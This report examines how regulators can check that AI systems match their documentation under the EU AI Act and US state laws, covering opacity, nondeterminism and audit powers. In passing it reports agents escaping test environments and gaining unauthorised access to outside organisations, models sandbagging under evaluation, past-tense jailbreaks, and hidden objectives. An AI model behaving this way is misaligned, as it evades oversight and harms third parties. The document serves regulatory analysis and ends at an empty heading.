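# Documentation versus verification in the enforcement of AI regulation

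## Why it is hard to check that an AI system does what its documents say

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) relies largely on written statements by the companies that build and use AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. This documentation has to demonstrate compliance with the Act's requirements, according to *VERA* (2026), a paper on software for assessing language models under the Act. An official who receives the documentation must then confirm that it describes the system the public uses, and that the system behaves as described.

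Before the Act existed, the European Commission warned in its February 2020 White Paper on AI that features such as opacity and unpredictability "may make it hard to verify compliance with" existing EU law, and that authorities might lack the means to establish how a given decision was made. In the United States, *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, made the same point about opacity and noted that several federal regulators had complained of "black box" systems. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection."

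Documentation is what a developer or user of an AI system states in writing about its design, tests, limits and safeguards. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Verification is a check by someone other than the author of a statement, using evidence that would look different if the statement were false. Suppose a company's file states that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with making a weapon. The company may well have run a thousand such requests to get that figure, but the regulator has only the company's statement. To verify it, the regulator needs its own evidence, for instance from sending new requests to the chatbot that customers use.

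*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, makes nearly the same distinction. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. Asking for evidence that could have come out otherwise is a little stricter, because it rules out, for example, a checklist that confirms only that the file has a chapter on safety. A chapter with false content would pass that check too.

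### Learned weights and two kinds of opacity

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. If a benefits office's program rejects everyone whose income exceeds a limit, a line of its code contains that limit. An inspector can read the line and know how the rule will treat applicants it has never been tested on.

Developers choose an AI model's training data and objective, but nobody writes a rule behind any particular answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes how a model is made. The model passes its input through layers of simple processing units, and every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, across an immense number of examples. The result is billions or trillions of numbers. A language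 model uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), adds one token to the text, and starts again. A product can also contain more than one model and other software. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, and a change to any of these can change what a user sees.

AI systems are hard to check for both technical and commercial reasons. Even with all of a model's weights, researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, because the model spreads information across many units, and existing techniques for interpreting models need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Developers also keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems they found and the results of their internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges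 that they have legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but adds that secrecy can also conceal problematic practices.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, recall a case that involves both kinds. Amazon developed a CV-screening tool that systematically disadvantaged women. The tool had learned the pattern from data, so there was no sexist rule for anyone to read. Amazon found the problem by testing. Rejected applicants could hardly have done so, since each would have seen one decision and only the company could see them all.

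A regulator can order a company to open its files, but the company cannot explain a computation that its own engineers do not understand. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg nevertheless think that technical opacity gets too much weight. They argue that the company chose the opaque algorithm, and that a more explainable one often performs nearly as well. Even where it does not, the company can still disclose its training data, objectives and error rates.

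According to *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, engineers know how to build inherently interpretable models for tables of structured data, such as those a lender might use, but the same work for images or audio is at an early stage. The argument from choice is therefore strong against an opaque credit score and much weaker against a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker had no interpretable alternative of similar ability. The argument about disclosure holds for both. But error rates and training data are evidence of how well a system has worked so far, and do not establish what it will do with an untried input.

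### Why the same question can get different answers

AI systems are often non-deterministic as well as opaque, which makes them harder to check. The same input can give different outputs on different runs because of deliberate random sampling, numerical differences between runs, or changes of version or settings.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one run in which a model gave the next token a 49.75% probability of being "know", 43.91% of being "have" and 3.18% of being "need". Developers normally design chatbots to draw at random from such a list, so a chatbot would continue with "know" about half the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer should be identical every time.

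In practice it usually is not, and the reason lies in how computers add. A computer stores most numbers with a limited count of digits and rounds off the rest. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first step gives 1,004, which the machine rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,004 again, and the total is **1,000**.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first step gives 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which the machine rounds to **1,010**.

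The exact answer is 1,008, but the calculation gives different wrong answers depending on the order of addition. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model's sums are far longer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, demonstrates the effect with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 shuffled orders produced 102 different totals, all close to zero.

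Errors this small matter only when two tokens are almost tied. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the run above on a different set-up, with sampling still off, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the top-ranked token changed. The two texts diverge from that point because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

The order of addition differs between runs mainly because servers process the requests of many users together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same results. This means that a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most models, finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Users cannot see how many other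 people are sending requests at that moment, so the system is non-deterministic for them even though it is deterministic from the operator's side. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and brings the resulting fix to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the openly available model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the company replaced the routines that do the model's arithmetic with versions that add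 numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix slows the model down. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. After Thinking Machines Lab improved one component, they took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the standard software. The company says it had not made much effort to optimise the fix, so the slowdown could well shrink.

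Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but hardware and batch size can also affect how often a model is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations (two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, three batch sizes) with sampling off. For one small reasoning model, a type that writes out long intermediate steps, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That set has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the effect. On a collection of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Doing the arithmetic with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed the variation on the small set and nearly all of it on the large one.

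Higher precision makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. A fixed order of addition instead makes the same errors recur, but it guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the other factors that alter low-level results. A regulator who runs the same weights on other machines may therefore get different text without anyone being at fault.

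A system's answers can also change because the developer retrains the model, edits its standing instructions, adjusts a filter or raises the temperature. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems change constantly in such ways, and that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a further complication in systems that look up documents before answering. Even when the user's question stays the same, the text that reaches the model depends on what the search returns that day. Someone who sees only the answers may be unable to tell a new version of the system from the variation that sampling and rounding cause in a fixed one.

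### A repeatable system can still be unpredictable

Applying the Thinking Machines fix everywhere would make runs repeatable, so asking a system the same question again would produce the same answer. Most of the regulator's problem would remain, because the fix provides no information about how the system would answer a question that nobody has asked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense. A fully deterministic model with that flaw would refuse the present-tense request every time and answer the past-tense one every time. A tester who tried only the present tense would record a perfect score that anyone could reproduce.

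*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with the certification of aircraft software, treats non-determinism and the lack of traceable code as one problem. The aviation standard DO-178C assumes that the same input gives the same output, and the paper claims that a neural network trained on data does not satisfy this assumption. The Feynman experiment shows that it can. CoDANN II, a study of neural networks in aviation that the paper quotes, describes the more serious problem: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." An aviation engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and can therefore reason about flights that no test covered. A trained network has no such code, even if its answers repeat. Non-determinism is easier to address, since engineers know how to remove much of it and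 roughly how large the trade-offs are.

### Three links between a file and the system in use

Anyone who reads a developer's file and draws a conclusion about the product that people use relies on three links:

1. The documents are true of the system that the developer tested.
2. The system that the developer tested is the one in use.
3. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.

All of these conditions have to hold, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, even perfect proof that a company runs the model it tested is of little use if the tests were poor.

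A company's documents can misdescribe the system it tested even when the company is honest. *VERA* describes how staff write the release documentation after the tests, and how the filed document stops matching the evaluation as colleagues repeat or update the runs. The results often appear as a table of scores with no link to the tests that produced them. Commercial opacity keeps outsiders from seeing this, or whether the company, as Brundage and colleagues put it, softened or withheld negative findings. Because of technical opacity, a checker who has the model's weights cannot confirm from the weights alone a claim such as "the model ignores the applicant's sex". Non-determinism makes repeating the test less conclusive. If a file reports 80% accuracy and a checker gets 76%, the company may have inflated its figure, or the checker may have used a different batch size.

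Non-determinism interferes more directly with checking which system is in use. If every system were deterministic and everyone ran it on the same equipment, a single differing answer would prove that something had changed. But two answers from the unmodified Qwen set-up would nearly always differ. The checker therefore has to compare many answers statistically, and random variation can still mask a small alteration. Inspecting the server would be simpler, but commercial opacity rules it out.

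Test results would not reliably show how an AI system behaves in use even if the system were fully open and fully repeatable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evaluation gap" and cites an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals. In other experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. It is unclear how common this is outside the laboratory. Technical opacity matters here because a checker cannot find out what the tests missed by reading the model's weights.

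This inference is even weaker for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that reaches the same outcome on every attempt and one that also takes similar steps to get there. An agent might book the right flight in all ten attempts but, during one of them, read a file it should not have opened. A test that scores only outcomes would miss this, and the paper notes that compliance is harder to audit when the sequence of actions varies.

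### Two conclusions

Testing alone cannot guarantee that an AI system does what its documents say. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that real conditions of use have no limit, and that no finite set of tests can guarantee how a neural network will behave across all of them. The same is true of ordinary software, but there an inspector can also read the code, so the argument depends mostly on the opacity of neural networks. The paper comes close to concluding that regulators cannot confirm that a system matches its documents, but it leaves open how much they could learn by other means or by accepting less than a guarantee.

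Regulators can confirm some of what a company says about its AI system. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each requiring auditors to take less on trust and costing more than the last. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommend the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. On this account, regulators can already do a good deal to catch errors, but much less to rule out deliberate deception.

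Some statements about an AI system may be easier to check than others. Anyone who can send a chatbot questions can estimate how often it refuses them. It is harder to check a statement that a model has no hidden objective, because a model with one could give the same answers as a model without one.

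## What regulators may demand under current law

AI laws can let officials demand four kinds of evidence: documents, test results, access to the system and independent audits. A document contains whatever the developer wrote, and officials can check it for gaps and contradictions. Test results usually arrive as documents too, but they contain figures that others can try to reproduce. With access to the system, officials or the experts they appoint can run their own tests or inspect the weights. In an audit, an outside body examines the developer's evidence and reports on it, so its value depends on how much the auditor could see.

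The EU's AI Act provides for all four, but officials often have to show that documents are insufficient before they can look inside a system. Three American state laws on the most advanced models rely mainly on documents that developers publish, though the Illinois law also requires a yearly audit from 2028.

### The technical file for high-risk systems

The most detailed documentation duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI components in surgical robots. Article 11 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to draw up a technical file before sale and keep it up to date. The provider must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years.

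Annex IV of the Act sets the minimum content. For a CV-sorting tool, the file has to include:

- the tool's purpose and version, how this version relates to earlier ones, and the hardware and software it needs
- how the provider built it, including any model it took from another company, and the reasons for the main design choices
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
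- the test methods, the measures of accuracy and of possible discrimination, and the test logs and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign
- known limits, including accuracy for particular groups of people, and the arrangements for human oversight
- the provider's risk management, later changes to the tool, and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

The signed test reports and logs are probably the most useful part of the file for an official checking it. If the file gives the tool's accuracy as 90% but the test log shows 84%, the official can find the error without running the tool. However, the official cannot tell from the log whether the test was a good one, because the provider chose the test and the data.

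Annex IV also requires a version number but not a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights (a short code, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file). So even complete and accurate documentation does not establish that the weights on the company's servers are the ones the company tested.

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to produce these files. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and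 users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also let small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, give the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

### Self-assessment and assessment by an outside body

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring, education and credit, assess themselves. Annex VI gives them three things to check:

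1. Their quality management system, meaning their written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, meets the Act's requirements.
2. The technical file shows that the AI system complies.
3. The way they designed the system, and the way they monitor it after sale, match the file.

A careful provider will catch some of its own mistakes this way. But nobody outside the company takes part, so a false statement in the file could pass all three checks.

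Annex VII describes assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to certify products. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places, can require this assessment. Even then, providers may assess their own systems if they have fully applied technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the requirements.

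A notified body must audit the provider's quality management system and then read the technical file, with full access to the training and test data where its task requires it. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also examine the trained model, including its weights, but only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. After issuing a certificate, it audits the provider periodically to confirm that the provider still follows its procedures. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance.

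This verifies the first link in the chain from file to public use, since an outsider can discover that the documents misdescribe the system the provider tested. It is weaker evidence about which system runs a year later. The periodic audits cover the provider's procedures, so if the provider swapped a model without disclosing it, an audit would catch the change only if it had left traces in the provider's records.

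For AI in regulated products, the law on that product determines whether an outside body takes part in the assessment. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body checks the AI in the same assessment and has the Annex VII powers over data, tests and models. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer does not need outside assessment merely because its product includes a high-risk AI component.

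In Recital 125 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators justified leaving so much to self-assessment by citing professional certifiers' limited experience with this kind of risk. They proposed restricting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

### Logs, data and source code

National market surveillance authorities, the same kind of bodies that check toys and electrical goods, enforce the rules once a system is on sale. Part of their evidence comes from logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both the provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

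For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the log must contain: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who confirmed the result. For other systems, it specifies only the log's purposes, such as helping to identify risks and substantial modifications. A hiring tool's log might therefore record the time and the score but omit the model version. Logs are valuable because they come from real use rather than tests, although the provider designs the software that writes them.

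Article 74 gives the authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, where they need it for their task. They can see the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

Checking a trained model may require its weights as well as its source code. Annex VII expressly covers trained models and their parameters, but the clause in Article 74 mentions only source code. An authority that wants the weights may have to argue that "source code" includes them, or rely on its general powers to demand technical information.

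Those general powers come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which lets authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity and take them apart. Acquiring an online system this way would presumably mean opening an ordinary customer account. An undercover test is good evidence about the system in use, because the provider cannot prepare a special version for an inspector it does not recognise. Under Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test if documents are not enough to establish whether the law has been broken.

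The Digital Omnibus on AI moved some of this work to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. With some exceptions, the AI Office now has sole authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain it and retain data. Its inspectors can copy records, question staff, seal premises and bring in outside experts. The AI Office can impose a penalty for each day that a company refuses to cooperate.

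These inspectors may enter only premises in the Union. They can also inspect remotely, but a company with its engineers and servers in California could keep inspectors from examining the machines in person. Until the high-risk rules apply, these powers mostly serve to enforce the Act's bans and its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

### General-purpose models

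The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. These rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are established, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 53 requires every provider to document the model's design, training process, data and computing power, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request.

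Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

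If the Commission doubts that a provider complies, it has four main powers:

1. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. Under Article 93, it can require corrective measures, and can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled.
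4. Under Article 101, it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation and giving misleading answers are both grounds for a fine.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It does not have to evaluate any model, so a provider could in principle sell models in the EU for years on the basis of documents alone.

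Article 92 mentions access only through programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Evaluators can receive every level of access that the provider's employees have.

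Two of the procedural rules are especially important for verification. The provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, such as a limit on the number of requests that prevents evaluators from finishing a test. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do, because a provider that could read the test questions might adjust its model to them and make it look better than it is on later tests with similar questions.

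The Commission's experts must also be independent. To judge this, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, staff or management, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, since many of them have worked for the companies they would examine.

The Commission's options can also depend on an evaluation. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It does not need an evaluation to make a provider complete its documentation. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent infringement.

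The definition of a general-purpose AI model in the European Union's *AI Act Documents* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before release, and it is debatable how far the Commission's powers reach during that time.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The providers' duties had applied for a year by then, and officials had been talking with providers about compliance. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these discussions as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for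 cases where discussions are not enough.

The Commission seems to have published no date for its first formal requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date fits an interview given that week by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, who confirmed that the Commission had just used its new powers for the first time (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August).

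Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring the second request can lead to a fine.

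Later press reports give other dates. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to dozens of companies on 1 September, and the German wire story *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on 9 October. One or both reports may describe the August letters. When Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a Dublin conference in October, the topics were again security, external evaluation and monitoring.

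The October reports concerned AI agents that had broken out of tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by the broadcaster Euronews, describes two incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

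In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

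The Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation by that date, though it could have begun one without publicity. Its known enforcement has therefore produced documents and written answers. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that a different EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos, so this does not show whether the Commission could get access from an unwilling provider.

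In September a Commission spokesman threatened stronger measures, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office may not have enough people to establish when such a step is justified. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to the European Parliament, with over 40 people in the AI safety unit out of more than 140 in the whole office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

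Pour Demain was also among the organisations behind an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for instance, computing power and evaluation results. Their description of the Act is fair on the public record so far, since the Commission has the legal power to verify but has yet to show that it can use it.

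### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security.

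SB 53 gives officials no right to run a model or inspect its weights. But it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it penalises large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

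The attorney general needs a reason to suspect that a statement is false before bringing such a case. SB 53 provides two sources of information beyond the published documents. It protects employees who report serious dangers, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An incident is evidence of how a model actually behaves, which tests may have failed to predict. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence of safety, because the developer may have missed an incident or not reported it.

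New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). They can already register with the state. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline could help investigators, since developers change their systems often and evidence of what was running may not last.

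Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits, starting in 2030, of whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, but legislators removed the clause before passing the law.

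An audit of that kind examines the developer's conduct. If a framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date and interview the staff who ran the tests. This would expose a test that never happened, but it would expose a poor test only if the auditor also had to judge the test's quality. It would establish which model customers are using only if the auditor could examine the servers. How much the Illinois audits verify will depend on whether auditors get that kind of access or only records.

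Other required audits are narrower or cover different things. Under the EU's Annex VII, a notified body examines both a particular high-risk system and its maker's procedures. New York City's hiring law requires a bias audit of the statistics on whom a tool selects. A company could therefore pass one of these audits and fail another.

### Why some lawmakers and companies prefer disclosure

One argument for disclosure is that nobody yet knows which tests a law should require. Tests for dangerous abilities change as quickly as the models do, and a test fixed in law could be obsolete before the first audit. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, preferring disclosure to the prescriptive technical requirements of an earlier California bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that bill, which would have required annual outside audits, in 2024,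 partly because rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

Checks can also mislead. If inexperienced auditors certify a model after weak tests, the public may trust it more than an uncertified one without good reason. The EU's legislators had a related concern about inexperienced certifiers when they chose self-assessment for most high-risk systems. Mandatory checks also cost money, which burdens small companies most, and each outsider with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft.

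These are good reasons not to write a particular test into law, but weaker reasons to have no outside check at all. A law can require an independent evaluation and let the evaluator choose the test, as Article 92 roughly does. The security argument applies mainly to the weights and hardly at all to sending a chatbot questions. The cost argument is weak for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

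Disclosure also lets developers decide what they are measured against. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this is a problem even where officials have access, because providers partly define what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. It would help officials compare companies' claims, but they would still have to check whether the claims were true. China's regulators, by contrast, have set their own test requirements for chatbots.

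Some of the disagreement may fade as testing improves. A few leading developers have already invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies, but a voluntary arrangement covers only the companies that agree to it, on terms they help set.

### Which evidence each law can provide

The table shows how far each power lets an outsider check the three links between a developer's file and the system in use. "Partly" means the evidence can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

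| Law or power | Evidence obtainable | Documents true of the tested system? | Tested system is the one in use? | Tests predict behaviour in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, self-assessment (Annex VI) | The provider's own file and test reports | No outside check | No outside check | No outside check |
| AI Act, outside assessment (Annex VII) | File, data, new tests; weights as a last resort | Yes | Partly, through periodic audits | Partly, through new tests |
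| AI Act, market surveillance (Article 74 and the 2019 regulation) | File, data, logs, undercover samples; source code as a last resort | Yes | Partly, through undercover samples | Partly, through logs |
| AI Act, AI Office inspections (Article 75a) | Records, staff explanations, access to the system | Yes | Yes, if inspectors can examine the running system | Partly, through logs and tests |
| AI Act, information requests (Article 91) | Documents and written answers | Partly, through contradictions | No | No |
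| AI Act, model evaluations (Article 92) | Interfaces, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure | Yes | Yes, if evaluators examine the hosting infrastructure | Partly, through new tests |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblowers | Partly, through whistleblowers | Partly, through whistleblowers | Partly, through incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Partly, through contradictions | No | Partly, through incident reports |
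| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Yes, if auditors see the underlying records | Only if auditors can examine the servers | Only if auditors can run or review tests |

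## Checking the documents, and what a paper check misses

An official can learn a lot from a developer's file before running any test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides assessment into controls, which examine a company's procedures and records, and tests, which measure what a system does. A document review consists almost entirely of controls. It can show that a file is incomplete, contradictory or unsupported by test records, but not that a file without these faults is true, because a company that invents a result can also invent the log behind it.

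### Reviewing a file in four steps

The reviewer starts by checking that the file is complete. For a high-risk system in the EU, the reviewer goes through the list in Annex IV and notes which page covers each item. An item counts only if the text is specific to the system. A chapter on training data that reads "we follow best practice in data governance" does not count, because it omits where the data came from.

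The reviewer then looks for contradictions. The test report should name the same version as the system description, the test should predate the release, and the numbers of applicants in each group should add up to the total. Buscemi and colleagues also recommend checking that the company keeps its documents under version control, a way of storing files that preserves every earlier draft. The reviewer can then see, for instance, whether someone raised an accuracy figure without running a new test.

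The reviewer then traces each important claim to a test record. An accuracy figure should be backed by a log of the date, the version, the test data and the individual results, so that the reviewer can recalculate it. A claim without a test record may still be true, but the reviewer has only the company's word for it. Buscemi and colleagues want evidence of performance to be traceable to the system's requirements, risks and intended purpose, so the reviewer should also start from these and look for the matching tests. For example, if the company lists lower scores for older applicants as a risk, some test should have measured scores by age.

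That leaves the vague statements, which no test record could contradict. The reviewer asks the company to restate each of them as a claim that could turn out false. Take the sentence "Our CV-sorting tool treats men and women fairly." To make it testable, the company has to specify five things, for example:

- system version: release 4.2
- setting: the default settings, with a shortlist cut-off of 70 points
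- measure: the share of women shortlisted, divided by the share of men shortlisted
- threshold: at least 0.9
- conditions of use: applications in English for office jobs.

The new claim is that "when release 4.2 sorts English-language applications for office jobs, with default settings and a cut-off of 70 points, it shortlists women at no less than 0.9 times the rate for men." Suppose a regulator runs the tool on applications for such jobs from 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and it shortlists 600 men and 420 women. The rates are 30% and 21%, the ratio is 0.7, and the claim is false. This result would not have disproved the original sentence, because the company could have replied that it meant something else by "fairly".

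The company should restate the claim itself, or at least sign the restated version. Otherwise it can object later that it never promised a ratio of 0.9. Restating the claim also shows what it leaves out. This one does not cover warehouse jobs, applications in French or differences by race, so the reviewer can ask whether the company tested any of these.

### New York City's hiring law

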